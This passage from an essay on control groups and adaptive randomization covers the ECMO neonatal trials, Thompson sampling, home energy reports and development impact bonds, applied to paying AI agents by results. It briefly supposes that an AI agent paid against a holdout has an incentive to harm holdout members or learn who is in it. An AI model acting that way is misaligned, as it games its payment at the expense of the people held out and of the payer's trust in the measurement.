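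The rule was to stop randomizing once the urn had gained ten balls of one kind, which happened after the tenth baby. Two more babies then got ECMO without a draw. All eleven babies who got ECMO survived, and the one baby who did not get it died. Three of these survivors later died. Two had conditions that doctors had not diagnosed before ECMO, and the third had suffered a brain hemorrhage during treatment.

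The single control patient was an unsurprising result of the urn design. If every baby on ECMO lives and every baby on conventional care dies, the urn assigns an average of two of the first ten babies to conventional care, with a 36% chance of assigning one or none. Bartlett and colleagues wrote that they should have started with two or three pairs of balls. Three pairs would have raised the average to about three controls and cut the chance of one or none to 13%.

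### Harvard and Britain try again

Ware and colleagues at two Harvard hospitals decided that the Michigan results did not justify routine use of ECMO. They designed a trial that would use ordinary, balanced randomization until four babies in either group had died, then give all later babies the other treatment. Randomization ended after four of the 10 babies on conventional care had died. None of the nine babies on ECMO had died. The hospitals then gave ECMO to 20 more babies, of whom 19 survived.

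In Britain, 55 hospitals randomized 185 babies, 93 to a policy of referral for ECMO and 92 to conventional care. Clinica's *UK trial confirms validity of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO)* reports that 68% of the ECMO group survived, against 41% of the conventional group, which works out to 30 and 54 deaths. Bennett, Johnson and colleagues (2001), in *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation*, followed the survivors to age four and again found that the ECMO policy had improved survival, with a favorable outcome.

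| Trial | Deaths with conventional care | Deaths with ECMO |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, published 1985 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 11 |
| Harvard, randomized phase | 4 of 10 | 0 of 9 |
| Harvard, after randomization stopped | no babies assigned | 1 of 20 |
| UK, published 1996 | 54 of 92 | 30 of 93 |

The historical baseline was unreliable. In their hospitals' records, Ware's team found 13 babies as sick as those they planned to enroll, of whom 11 had died. In the trial, only 4 of 10 died on conventional care. Ware says the team had searched the records for subgroups with high mortality, which would have exaggerated the danger, though the difference could also be due to chance. A payer who assumed that 80% of babies would die without ECMO, and saw every ECMO baby survive, would have credited ECMO with saving 80 babies in every 100. The estimate from the Harvard holdout is 40, and from the British trial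 26.

### What one control baby saved and cost

An even split of the ten babies randomized in Michigan would have put five on conventional care instead of one. If ECMO would have saved all four additional babies, the urn prevented about three deaths at the 80% death rate the team expected under conventional care, or between one and two at the rate later seen at Harvard.

In exchange, the trial provided almost no information about how such babies fared without ECMO. Critics pointed out that the one control baby was the sickest in the study. Bartlett and colleagues relied on past death rates instead, but skeptics also doubted those rates. The result also depended heavily on chance in the random assignment. If the two treatments had been equally good, the rule would still have selected ECMO as the winner half the time.

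Some statisticians were convinced anyway. In a reply printed with Ware's paper, Donald Berry argued that the Michigan results and the historical records together already showed that ECMO worked, so it was unethical for Harvard to randomize babies to conventional care. *Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) gives an idea of how little data this view requires, calculating that if 80% of babies survived with ECMO and 20% without it, an optimal trial would typically stop after two babies per group. But the calculation uses the historical survival rate, and a much higher proportion of the Harvard controls survived.

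The Harvard trial was a direct response to Michigan's lack of controls, so the clearest harm from Michigan's urn design was to the ten Harvard babies on conventional care, four of whom died. The deaths in the British trial are harder to attribute to the urn design. If the trial's 92 control babies had died at the same rate as the ECMO group, about 24 fewer would have died. But a larger Michigan trial might not have prevented those deaths, because the Harvard trial had ten controls and still didn't settle the question in Britain. Macrae and Field (2016), in *Our study 20 years on*, recall that the poor quality of both American trials held back wider use of ECMO, and that doctors were also concerned about the lack of evidence on cost-effectiveness.

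Ten controls at Michigan would still have been a reasonable choice. Ware notes that an ordinary trial with ten babies per group would have been large enough to detect the difference that doctors expected. It would have put nine more Michigan babies on conventional care, and perhaps four to seven more would have died. Those deaths would have been terrible, and the Harvard investigators rejected the same design because eight or more control babies might have died. But the Harvard trial ended up with ten controls anyway, and would have needed fewer if Michigan had provided some of them.

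The urn also damaged the reputation of adaptive trials. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023) report in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* that researchers seldom used response-adaptive assignment for the next 20 years, largely because of the controversy. They think this was unfair to the many other available methods, including some designed to avoid such a lopsided result.

### Thompson's rule

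In 1933, William Thompson proposed setting each patient's chance of getting a treatment equal to the current probability that it is the better one. If the evidence so far makes treatment B 80% likely to be better, the next patient has an 80% chance of getting B. His method is now a standard solution to bandit problems, in which someone must choose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, like a gambler facing several slot machines. Websites and recommendation systems routinely face such problems.

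The first two Michigan babies make a convenient example. Suppose every survival rate from 0% to 100% was equally likely beforehand for each treatment. Call the survival rate *p* with ECMO and *q* with conventional care. One survivor on ECMO makes high values of *p* more likely, so its density becomes 2*p*. One death on conventional care makes low values of *q* more likely, so its density becomes 2(1 − *q*). For any given *p*, the probability that *q* is lower is 2*p* − *p*². Averaging this over all values of *p* gives the probability that ECMO is better:

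*P(p > q) = ∫ 2p(2p − p²) dp = 4/3 − 1/2 = 5/6*

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The third baby would therefore have had a one in six chance of conventional care, compared with one in four under the urn. The gap widens as more ECMO babies survive:

| Baby | Chance of conventional care, urn | Chance of conventional care, Thompson's rule |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |
| Second | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
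| Third | 1 in 4 | 1 in 6 |
| Fourth | 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 |
| Tenth | 1 in 11 | 1 in 55 |

Thompson's rule would have made Michigan's problem worse. If ECMO babies had kept surviving, there would have been a 50% chance that no other baby would get conventional care, even if the trial never ended. *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) proposes slowing the rule down by giving some weight at the start to the possibility that the treatments are equally good. The more weight it gets, the closer the assignment odds stay to 50:50.

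Kasy and Sautmann's exploration sampling has a different purpose, which is to choose the best policy once the experiment is over. If *P* is the probability that an option is the best, Thompson's rule gives it a share *P* of the next participants, while exploration sampling gives it a share proportional to *P*(1 − *P*). With three options whose probabilities are 70%, 20% and 10%, the shares become 46%, 35% and 20%. The leader gets fewer people than under Thompson's rule, and its closest rivals get more, because the experimenter needs to tell them apart. With only two options, *P*(1 − *P*) is the same for both, so the split is always even. Exploration sampling can therefore drop weak versions of an AI agent quickly, but it doesn't shrink the holdout when the only options are having the agent and going without it.

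### Power, drift and late arrivals

Adaptive rules can make a trial less likely to detect a real difference, because they leave fewer people in one group and let early luck influence the rest of the trial. Robertson and colleagues simulated trials of 654 patients in which 25% recover on one treatment and 35% on the other:

| Rule | Average number on the worse treatment | Average recoveries |
|---|---|---|
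| Even split | 327 | 196 |
| Play-the-winner urn | 304 | 199 |
| Thompson's rule | 97 | 220 |
| Everyone on the better treatment | 0 | 229 |

Thompson's rule achieves most of the possible benefit on average, but it sometimes settles on the worse treatment. In the worst 2.5% of trials, at least 505 of the 654 patients got that treatment. The risk is higher in small trials and when the treatments are more similar, although a mistake matters less when they are nearly equal.

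Adaptive assignment does not always reduce power. Some rules aim to minimize failures at a given level of power, and in simulations they have matched or slightly exceeded the power of an even split. But they also protect fewer patients than other adaptive rules. In the same simulated trials, they produced 199 recoveries, only three more than the even split. The benefit can still be large. *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009) estimates that such a rule would have led to 74 deaths on average in the UK ECMO trial, eight fewer than the 82 it gives for the actual trial (the published survival rates imply 84). The rule assigned more babies to ECMO than to conventional care in all 10,000 simulations, while the play-the-winner urn assigned more to conventional care in 114 of them.

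Drift is a more serious problem for adaptive assignment. If patients who join later are healthier, or if ordinary care improves, the treatment that gets most of the late patients will look better than it is. In one set of simulations that Robertson and colleagues describe, the treatments were always equally good, but the success rate rose by 24 percentage points over the trial. Almost 25% of trials using an assignment rule designed mainly to benefit patients showed a false difference between treatments, instead of the intended 5%. Rules that kept a reasonable number of people in the control group were much less vulnerable. Researchers can also correct for drift by comparing only people who joined at about the same time, though this reduces statistical power.

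Adaptive trials also treat people differently depending on when they arrive. The first Michigan baby had a one in two chance of missing ECMO, and the tenth had one in eleven. Unlike a baby who cannot breathe, someone offered an AI agent can wait for better odds. If well-informed people wait, late joiners will differ from early ones, and the trial's own design will have caused this drift in its participants.

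The ethicists Hey and Kimmelman questioned in 2015 whether changing the odds of assignment makes a trial more ethical. In *Adaptive trials, efficiency, and ethics*, Hey argues that researchers can't justify a trial by its benefits to participants, since the trial is testing those benefits, and that people therefore shouldn't join an adaptive trial thinking it must be better for them. In *Outcome-adaptive randomization in clinical trials* (2019), Sim adds that the method only partly answers the usual objection to randomizing, because some patients still get the treatment that seems worse.

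The statistician Colin Begg went further and called response-adaptive randomization unethical. Baas, Pin and colleagues (2026) reply in *Rejoinder* that this misunderstands clinical equipoise, which never required experts to be evenly divided. They argue that if 40% of experts would recommend a treatment, and may ethically give it to all their own patients, it can't be wrong for a trial to assign it to some people.

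This reply justifies uneven odds only while a reasonable minority of experts still supports the treatment that is doing worse so far. If nobody would recommend that treatment, lowering the odds of getting it to 1 in 55 does not make it acceptable, because a baby assigned to it loses as much as before. Ware preferred Harvard's abrupt switch because it avoided a long period in which an occasional baby would get what looked like the inferior treatment.

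AI agents allow a fairer arrangement than was possible for the newborns. The payer can provide the assistance in rounds and draw a new holdout from everyone enrolled each time. Half the people go without the agent in the first round, but in the next they have the same chance of getting it as newcomers. People who enrolled early still lose some help, but they also benefit from the better odds their results made possible.

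### Letting preferences change the odds

Researchers can also reduce the welfare lost by withholding treatment if they more often hold out people who want the treatment less or would benefit less from it. *Incorporating ethics and welfare into randomized experiments* (Narita, 2021) proposes a design in which a computer gives each participant the same budget of artificial money to buy chances of getting each treatment. A treatment costs less for people it is predicted to help more. The computer adjusts prices until demand matches the number of places available, then draws lots using the chances people have bought.

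Suppose two people want an AI tutor equally, but past data suggest that it would help one of them twice as much. That person faces a lower price and gets a better chance of having the tutor. If two people would benefit equally but only one cares about having it, the other can give up their chance. The design changes who is likely to be in the holdout, but it doesn't have to make the holdout smaller.

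Narita tested the design with data on 1,540 Kenyan households from an experiment that protected springs from contamination. In the original experiment, protection reduced child diarrhea by about 4.5 percentage points. In simulations with the same number of places, households valued their assigned treatment 89% more under the market design than under ordinary randomization. The predicted reduction in diarrhea across all households was also 0.8 percentage points larger, and the estimates of the treatment effect were about as precise.

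These gains depend on the predictions being right, and the simulation used effects estimated from the same households. With a new AI agent, perhaps nobody knows yet who benefits. A company that is paid for results shouldn't supply the predictions, because it could steer people toward or away from the holdout. But people's own preferences are available from the start, and Narita found that people would rarely gain much by misreporting them.

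Everyone in Narita's simulation kept at least a 20% chance of each option. Without that minimum, the people who most wanted protected water might all have received it. The holdout would then have included nobody like them, so the experiment could not have measured how protection affected them.

### Paying correctly when the odds change

An adaptive trial can still produce a fair baseline if someone records each person's odds of assignment to each group before the draw. Suppose an AI agent raises the welfare of everyone who gets it by 10 points. In spring, the payer gives each of 100 people even odds of getting the agent. The results are good, so in autumn the payer holds out only 10 of the next 100. By then the local economy has recovered, which raises everyone's welfare by 20 points with or without the agent.

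| | Holdout | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spring | 50 people, average 50 | 50 people, average 60 |
| Autumn | 10 people, average 70 | 90 people, average 80 |
| Simple average | 53.3 | 72.9 |
| Weighted average | 60 | 70 |

The simple averages make the agent look almost twice as good as it is, because most of the people who had it joined after the recovery. At $10 per point for each of the 140 principals, the payer would owe about $27,300 instead of $14,000. If the economy had declined instead, the payer would have underpaid the agent by making the same mistake.

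Researchers can correct for this by weighting each person by one divided by their chance of being assigned to their group. The spring holdout members had a 50% chance, so each counts as two people. The autumn members had a 10% chance, so each counts as ten. Both seasons then represent 100 people, and the holdout's average is 60. The same calculation for the people with the agent gives 70, and the difference is the true 10 points. Narita's design allows a similar correction, in which researchers compare people who had the same chance of assignment and then average the results of those comparisons.

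Weighting also fixes a subtler error that can occur without drift. Suppose half of people do well without the agent, and the payer starts by holding out one person. If that person does badly, the payer holds out nobody else, and the recorded success rate is 0%. If they do well, the payer holds out one more, and the recorded rate is 100% or 50%. Over many repetitions the average is 37.5%, not 50%. A bad first result ends the holdout before later good results can offset it, so the baseline is too low and the agent earns too much.

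But the correction makes the baseline noisier. In the two-season example, ten people determine half of the baseline, so the 60 people in the holdout provide only as much precision as 33 would have at constant odds. At a 1% chance of being held out, each person held out would count as a hundred, and one person's bad month could noticeably change the bill. If the chance falls to zero, nobody is held out and there is no one to weight. Thompson's rule pushes the chance toward zero, which makes sense for someone who only wants to choose the better option, but a payer needs a new baseline every round, even after everyone agrees that the agent helps.

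A contract that bases payment on comparison with a holdout group should therefore set a minimum holdout share that adaptive assignment can't go below. Suppose 1,000 people are enrolled in each of ten rounds. Holding out half of them every time would mean 5,000 person-rounds without assistance. If the payer instead starts at half and drops to a minimum of 5% after the first round, the total is 950. The first round shows fairly quickly whether the agent helps, and each later round provides 50 people for the baseline. Fifty people give only a rough estimate for one round, so the payer might calculate the bill from several rounds combined.

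The agent's incentive to harm holdout members grows as the holdout shrinks, so the minimum also limits that incentive. An adaptive rule shrinks the holdout when the agent is doing well, which strengthens the incentive. The company that runs the agent should therefore have no part in setting the assignment odds or drawing the holdout, and the agent should not be able to find out who is in it.

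## Home energy reports: savings that count only if some customers are left out

For years, US utilities have withheld home energy reports from randomly chosen customers. A report is a letter or email that compares a household's energy use with that of similar homes and suggests ways to reduce it. The reports cost little, and recipients typically cut their electricity use by only 1% to 2%. Many trials have found that the reports work, yet a utility that wants official credit for the savings usually has to leave some customers out. In 2026 a group of consultants and utility employees argued that small utilities should be able to send the reports to everyone they can reach and estimate the savings another way.

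### Why utilities keep a control group

In 2012, Opower, the company that made the reports common, was sending them to 6.2 million households for 85 US utilities. J-PAL's *Opower*, a summary of trials at twelve utilities, gives an average saving of 2.0%, ranging from 1.4% to 3.3%. *The Short-Run and Long-Run Effects of Behavioral Interventions* (Allcott and Rogers, 2014) followed the three oldest programs, which covered 234,000 households, more than half of them in the control group. After about two years, Opower stopped the reports for a random third of the recipients, and their savings faded by only 10% to 20% a year. This holdout showed that analysts, who had usually assumed that savings would vanish as soon as the reports stopped, had understated the value of the saved electricity by more than half.

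Because the savings fade slowly after the reports stop, replacing the holdout each year is a problem for a payer. If the reports save a household 100 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year, a household whose reports stopped a year ago still saves 80 to 90 kWh, so a holdout of such households would hide most of the benefit. When a service teaches lasting habits, the holdout has to consist of people who have never had it, and some of them may have to wait a long time. *Home Energy Reports and Beyond* (Sussman, Johnson and Bradley-Wright, 2026) describes a group of customers around Puget Sound who had received reports since 2008. In 2022, evaluators found them still using 1.3% less electricity than the control group, which had gone without reports for about 14 years.

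Savings this small are hard to detect without a control group, because the weather or a new appliance can change a household's use by far more. The US Department of Energy's protocol for measuring them, *Chapter 17* (Stewart and Todd, 2020), recommends random assignment and often calls for thousands or tens of thousands of customers. It does not recommend any non-random method, because there is too little evidence that any works well, but it allows small utilities to consider alternatives. In its *Evaluation Framework for Pennsylvania Act 129 Phase V* (2026), the Pennsylvania PUC tells utilities to design trials that can estimate the saving to within 0.5% of annual use, with 95% confidence. For a home that uses 12,000 kWh a year, that margin is 60 kWh, so an approved trial could still misestimate a true saving of 150 kWh by 40%.

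Many states set savings targets for their utilities, and some utilities earn a percentage of the net benefits of their programs, so these estimates can affect what utilities earn. Sussman and colleagues, whose report Opower and other vendors helped to fund, also write that New York regulators suspect some of the savings come from customers who would have used less energy anyway, a concern that a random control group resolves.

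Stewart and Todd defend leaving some customers out of a trial. They note that programs often start with only some customers anyway, perhaps those in one county, and they think the knowledge gained justifies making the others wait. Their first point is reasonable for paper reports on a limited budget but weaker for emails.

### A proven service that saved less in Oregon

Energy Trust of Oregon, which runs efficiency programs for several utilities, began sending reports to Pacific Power customers in October 2020. Pacific Power was already sending them to its Washington customers through the same vendor, Bidgely. Energy Trust therefore took the Washington results, reduced them by 10%, and claimed first-year savings of 110 kWh per customer. It also kept a random control group. According to Energy Trust's *Home Energy Report Impact and Process Evaluation Final Report* (2024), the actual first-year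 saving was about 39 kWh.

Over a little more than three years, Energy Trust claimed 39.7 million kWh of savings, but the evaluators confirmed only 21.8 million. Energy Trust learned from the control groups that about 18 million kWh of the savings it had claimed did not exist. Those groups would have used about 6 million kWh less if they had also received reports and saved at the rate measured for recipients. Energy Trust had already started to correct its claims after Bidgely's first results from Oregon, using a new figure of 38 kWh for emailed reports. The evaluators confirmed 84% of the claims for emailed reports in the following year.

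The vendor's estimate of total savings was within 1% of the independent evaluators' figure, even though the vendor had an interest in reporting high savings. Both used the same random control groups, which left fewer judgment calls that could push the estimate up. For individual groups and years, however, the two estimates differed by up to 21%.

A vendor can still weaken a randomized trial if it controls the records. Bidgely designed the Oregon trial and supplied the list of customers in each group. According to the list, only 1% of the first group left in the first year, compared with about 10% in the second, so the evaluators suspected it was not the original. Without the original, they could not fully confirm the groups had started alike. Stewart and Todd recommend that an independent party assign customers to groups and that evaluators get energy data directly from the utility.

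Savings this small were hard to measure even with a large holdout. In Oregon's second group of customers, the evaluators compared roughly 37,500 recipients with 14,000 people in the control group. They estimated a first-year saving of 36 kWh, but the margin of error at 90% confidence was 42 kWh, so the reports might have saved nothing.

### The cost of a trial at a small utility

In *No Customer Left Behind*, Banta, Monohon and colleagues (2026) argue that small utilities shouldn't have to leave some customers out. Three of the paper's six authors work for the consultancy Evergreen Economics. The others work for Tacoma Power, Central Electric Cooperative and the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal power wholesaler that ran the pilot of the cooperative's reports. The utilities would benefit from easier rules, which is a reason to check the argument but not to dismiss it.

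In one example, a utility can reach 25,000 customers by email but not another 5,000. Reports save each recipient 60 kWh a year, worth $12 at 20 cents per kWh. A conventional trial sends reports to 15,000 of the reachable customers and withholds them from the other 10,000, for a net value of about $144,000 a year. Sending reports to all 25,000 raises the net value to $254,000, even though the evaluation costs more.

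The paper does not consider a small holdout. If the utility held out 5% of the 25,000, only 1,250 people would go without, and they would lose about $15,000 a year in total. With the costs that Banta and colleagues assume for a trial, the results would be:

| Design | Customers who get reports | Value of energy saved | Costs | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% holdout | 15,000 | $180,000 | $36,000 | $144,000 |
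| 5% holdout | 23,750 | $285,000 | $36,000 | $249,000 |
| No holdout | 25,000 | $300,000 | $46,000 | $254,000 |

Nearly all of the $110,000 difference between the paper's two options comes from the size of the holdout. Reducing the holdout from 5% to none adds only $5,000, because the more expensive evaluation uses up most of the extra savings.

These figures measure only money. A family that saves $12 by turning down the heating also has a colder house, so its welfare rises by less than $12. Some customers may even prefer not to get the reports. In Oregon, only 53% of those who read them were satisfied with the comparisons to similar homes.

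But 1,250 people are too few to measure a saving of 60 kWh. Results from a real trial at Tacoma Power, described below, suggest how much electricity use varies between households. If customers in the example vary as much, the power formula gives:

| People held out of 25,000 | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect | Chance of detecting 60 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,250 | 60 kWh | 170 kWh | 17% |
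| 10,000 | 27 kWh | 75 kWh | 61% |
| 12,500 | 26 kWh | 73 kWh | 63% |

The small holdout would usually fail to detect the saving, and its estimate would be far too noisy to use for a one-year bill. The conventional trial would fail to detect the saving about 40% of the time, and it would cost the people left out $120,000. No holdout at this utility could reach 80% power in a single year, so Banta and colleagues are right that the usual trial is poor value there.

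Small utilities could get a useful answer by pooling their results. If eight utilities of this size each held out 1,250 customers, the combined holdout would have 10,000 customers, as many as the single trial in the paper. The minimum detectable effect would fall to about 60 kWh, and each utility's customers would lose $15,000 a year instead of $120,000. The estimate would be an average across all eight, so it could not show that the reports had failed at one utility. Bonneville and its utilities already take part in regional evaluations, which would make pooling easier to organize.

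### Matching instead of randomizing

Central Electric Cooperative started emailing reports to about 26,000 of its 35,000 residential customers in December 2023 and kept no random control group. Banta and colleagues compared them with the other 9,000, who had either opted out of communications or never given the cooperative an email address.

After adjustment for the weather, customers who received the reports used 298 kWh a year less than before, but customers who didn't receive them also used 159 kWh less. The difference was 139 kWh, so a before-and-after comparison of recipients alone would have more than doubled the estimated saving.

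Subtracting the other customers' change isolates the effect of the reports only if recipients would have changed by the same amount without them. That was doubtful, because recipients had used more electricity from the start, especially in the early evening. Banta and colleagues therefore modeled each home's hourly use and its response to temperature. They sorted the homes into three types and paired each recipient with a similar non-recipient of the same type. Then they compared how far each home's use differed from its model's prediction after the reports began. Only 4,800 non-recipients were available for almost 18,000 recipients, so each non-recipient was paired with nearly four recipients on average.

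This method gave savings of 120 to 136 kWh a year, depending on whether the final calculation used monthly, daily or hourly data. A simpler method that paired homes on monthly use gave only 65 kWh, which could easily have been chance. Both methods produced groups with almost identical past use.

Banta and colleagues checked the hourly method at Tacoma Power, where a randomized trial had already measured the saving. The trial found a saving of 72 kWh, with a p-value of 0.018. If the reports had no effect, a result at least this far from zero would occur only 1.8% of the time. They then ignored the random control group and matched recipients to customers without email addresses. The matched estimate was close, at 84 kWh, but its p-value was 0.20, which implies a standard error of about 66 kWh and a 95% interval from roughly −45 to 213 kWh. The check could therefore easily have missed a bias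 as large as the saving itself.

A random holdout of 1,250 people would have been about as precise as matching. Its standard error would be 60 kWh, compared with 66 in the Tacoma check and about 68 for the hourly estimate at the cooperative. Imprecision is therefore not a reason to choose matching over a holdout of this size, and matching also risks bias.

Banta and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Schellenberg and others that tested several substitutes for randomization against a large randomized trial of home energy reports. One common form of matching overstated the savings by 89%, and other methods gave unstable results. None of these methods used hourly data, so the new method may well be better, but a single noisy check isn't enough to establish that.

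Evaluators also can't tell from hourly data what people are about to do. *Limitations of econometric evaluation of nonrandomized residential energy efficiency programs* (2022) examined rebates for efficient appliances in northern California. Households seemed to use more electricity after applying for a rebate, probably because they had just bought a new appliance. Comparing them with households that had similar past use would not correct for this if those households hadn't bought one.

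Despite the paper's title, matching also requires that some customers go without reports. About a quarter of the cooperative's customers did, though they weren't chosen at random. If the cooperative reached them all, it would have no comparison group. Reaching them might well be worthwhile, judging by Oregon's printed reports, which went to customers without email addresses on file. Those reports saved 55 kWh in their first year, compared with 36 to 39 kWh for the emailed ones.

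### When a proven service can drop its holdout

Banta and colleagues suggest that evaluators of proven programs should check whether the evidence contradicts the expected saving, rather than try to measure the saving exactly. This sensibly avoids repeating expensive trials, but it works only if the evaluation can detect a poor result. The cooperative expected to save about 100 kWh per customer, and its estimate had a standard error of 68 kWh. Even if the reports had saved nothing, the evidence would have been consistent with that expectation more than half the time.

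The weakness matters more when someone's pay depends on the estimate. At 20 cents per kWh and 26,000 recipients, the difference between the cooperative's 65 kWh and 136 kWh estimates would be worth about $370,000 a year. The money could make a company paid for savings more willing to believe, sincerely, that the more sophisticated method was better. Always reporting the higher of two unbiased, independent estimates this noisy would overstate the saving by about 38 kWh on average. The overstatement would be smaller if the methods used the same data, but a company could try many more than two methods.

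Reasonable methods tend to produce similar results with random assignment, as they did for the Oregon total, but can differ widely with matching. A payer who accepts a matched baseline should therefore at least have someone independent choose the comparison group and the method in advance.

A small utility may do better to send reports to everyone and credit a fixed saving per customer. The figure should come from recent randomized trials at similar utilities and be low enough to allow for differences between them. Oregon's experience shows why the trials have to be recent and local, and why somebody needs to keep running them, perhaps with the pooled holdouts described above. With a fixed figure, neither the vendor nor the utility could increase its payment by choosing a favorable method. But until the next trial, the vendor would be paid the same whether its reports got better or worse.

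If people have to sign up for a service, the provider can sometimes randomize who is invited instead of refusing anyone, a method that Stewart and Todd also recommend. Suppose 30% of invited customers sign up, compared with 10% of the others, and average energy use is 12 kWh lower in the invited group. If the invitation itself doesn't change energy use, the whole difference comes from the extra 20% who signed up because of it. The service therefore saved each of them 60 kWh on average, or 12 divided by 0.2. Dividing by 0.2 also makes the standard error five times as large, so the study would need about 25 times as many people for the same precision. That is too many for a small utility, but an AI company with millions of potential users could use the method.

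## Impact bonds that paid a charity against control villages

In an impact bond, investors pay for a social program in advance, and a funder repays them, usually with a profit, if the program gets results. Two such contracts measured results against villages randomly assigned to go without the program. In Kenya and Uganda, a charity that helps very poor people start businesses earned the largest payment available. Most of its field staff thought it was wrong to have control villages. In India, the founder of an education charity fought against having a control group but later said it was probably the best decision at the time. Neither charity had the money to reach everyone, so leaving out the control villages may not have made people worse off overall.

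### How the bond in Kenya and Uganda worked

An impact bond is a contract rather than a true bond. Brookings' *What Can We Learn from the Results* (2018), the transcript of a discussion about the Indian contract, describes three main parties. The investor gives the charity money to operate and bears the loss if the program fails. The charity runs the program, and an outcome funder repays the investor once an independent evaluator has confirmed the results.

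Village Enterprise, the charity in Kenya and Uganda, launched its bond in 2017 with $2.325 million from nine investors. The outcome funders were the British and American governments' aid agencies and an anonymous donor. The charity trained people living on less than $2.15 a day, organized them into groups of three, gave each group at least $150 to start a business and mentored them for a year.

*Village Enterprise Development Impact Bond Evaluation Findings* (Jimenez Gallardo, Kananu and colleagues, 2021) reports the trial behind the bond's results. The authors' firm, IDinsight, formed 241 pairs of villages that shared a mentor and randomly gave the program to one village in each pair, with the other as a control. The charity offered the program to 14,772 households. In 2021, between six months and two and a half years after the program ended for them, these households consumed $9.88 (6.3%)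 more per month than control households and had $40 (5.8%) more in net assets.

Village Enterprise's own before-and-after data had shown a 71% rise in consumption per person. The charity explains that these data covered only people who completed the program, included growth from other causes and were collected before the pandemic. People may also have given its interviewers more favorable answers. A contract based on a 71% rise would have paid about eleven times as much for consumption as one based on a 6.3% rise.

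### What the $4.28 million paid for

The funders agreed to pay about $1 for each $1 of extra household income, which they estimated from consumption and assets. As long as assets had not fallen, the formula was:

*payment per household = 24.3 × monthly gain − $77 + 120 × monthly gain*

The first term is the gain up to the survey, which took place an average of 24.3 months after the grants. The $77 is the average grant per household, which the funders had already reimbursed. The last term is the value of the gain after the survey if it continues forever, discounted by 10% a year. With a monthly gain of $9.88, the formula gives about $1,348.

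The charity received much less than that because the contract capped the total at $4,280,618. The funders had already paid $1.14 million for the grants and $0.65 million toward costs under terms renegotiated during the pandemic. That left $2.49 million, or about $169 per household, and the formula reaches $169 at a gain of only $1.70 a month. The payment would have been the same whether the trial found a gain of $2 or $10. Comparing against control villages protected the funders from paying in full for a program that did almost nothing, but the contract made no use of the trial's more precise estimate of the gain.

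An earlier trial, which began in 2014, had already made such a failure unlikely. Researchers assigned 6,378 households in 138 villages to one of six groups, including one that got the full program (Innovations for Poverty Action, *Variations of Ultra-Poor Graduation Programming in Uganda*). Innovations for Poverty Action's *Alleviating Poverty with an Integrated Microenterprise Program* reports that the results helped Village Enterprise win the bond over more than 80 other organizations. Jimenez Gallardo and colleagues convert the earlier result to a gain of $3.94 per household per month, which would also have earned the maximum under the final terms.

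The new trial found almost the same consumption gain in Uganda, $3.87, so funders learned little new about consumption from the control villages there. In Kenya, which the earlier trial had not covered, the gain was $15.20. A payer who applied the old Ugandan figure to Kenya would have greatly underestimated the program's effect, so the case for control villages was stronger in Kenya.

How long the gains last is less certain. In *The Fading Treatment Effects of a Multi-Faceted Asset-Transfer Program in Ethiopia*, Barker, Karlan and colleagues (2023) found that a similar program's effects on wealth and consumption were smaller after seven years than after two or three. They argue that this was mainly because control households had become better off. If the same happens in Kenya and Uganda, a formula that assumes a permanent gain overstates the benefit, and researchers would need a control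 group that still had not received the program to show this.

### What staff told the control villages

Before the draw, the charity's staff had to visit every village, ask local leaders to rank households by wealth, and then survey the poorest about their possessions. After the draw, half of the villages got nothing. If the program had served 60 households in each control village and helped them as much as it helped those in the treated villages, the added households would have gained about $143,000 a month in total.

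FCDO's *Village Enterprise Development Impact Bond* (2022), a case study for the British aid agency, reports that most staff, particularly those in the field, thought using control villages was ethically wrong. They disliked assessing people who might get nothing, and they did not know whether the charity would ever come back to serve those people. Some avoided telling villages that they had not been selected, and some stayed away later because villagers would ask when their turn was coming. Staff remembered similar problems from the 2014 trial. Many wanted to work under impact bonds again, but without a control group.

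The control villages received no program during the study, and FCDO's case study, published two years after the program ended, mentions no later one. Even if the charity had no money for these villages, it could have decided at the start what would happen to them and told them. The uncertainty may also have distorted the comparison, because a family that expects a grant next year might put off starting a business. Control households would then look poorer than if the charity had never visited. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but a clear answer would have prevented it.

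### Educate Girls in Rajasthan

Educate Girls sends volunteers door to door in rural India to find girls who are out of school, and it runs extra lessons for boys and girls in grades 3 to 5. A foundation linked to the bank UBS invested $270,000 in its bond, which ran from 2015 to 2018. Kitzmüller, McManus and colleagues (2018), in *Educate Girls Development Impact Bond*, report that a random half of 282 villages got the program. Eighty percent of the payment depended on how much more children learned in those villages than in the other half. The rest depended on enrollment, which the partners measured without a control group to save money.

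On a basic reading and math test, students in the program gained a total of 8,940 more levels than control students, or 160% of the target. The partners had lowered that target in the first year, but the charity would have beaten the original one by 34%, according to IDinsight's *Educate Girls Development Impact Bond Final Evaluation Report* (2018). Program students gained an average of 1.08 extra levels each, or 0.31 SD. At that rate, the 6,786 students in the control schools missed out on about 7,300 levels.

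Here too, an earlier randomized trial had provided a benchmark for the targets. The charity's founder, Safeena Husain, opposed running another, and the dispute nearly ended the negotiations. *A look inside the Educate Girls development impact bond* (Saldinger, 2016) reports that after the first year all the partners agreed a trial might not have been necessary.

By 2018 Husain had changed her mind. After two years the charity had reached only about half of its target, and comparison with the control schools showed that children who were often absent were not benefiting. The charity added home visits and remedial lessons, and two thirds of the total gain came in the third year. Students in the program improved most in Hindi, but so did students without it, and the program's effect was about three times as large in math and English. Kitzmüller and colleagues point out that without the control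 group, the charity might have put more effort into Hindi, where it helped least.

Husain told the Brookings audience that the charity was taking the improved lessons to more than 6,500 schools and almost a quarter of a million children. It is unclear whether the control schools were among them. IDinsight's *Educate Girls improving learning outcomes for millions of marginalized children in India* describes a later expansion that favored villages with many out-of-school girls, which is a sensible rule but gives former control villages no priority. Many control children could not have benefited anyway, because those in grade 3 or above when the trial began had finished grade 5 by the time it ended.

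The charity's expansion later included another trial with control schools, in Madhya Pradesh. IDinsight's *Evaluation of Educate Girls’ scale-up in India* reports an effect of 1.25 standard deviations after two years, four times the effect in Rajasthan. Researchers had little reason to doubt that the program would help, but they did not know by how much.

### When a lottery withholds nothing

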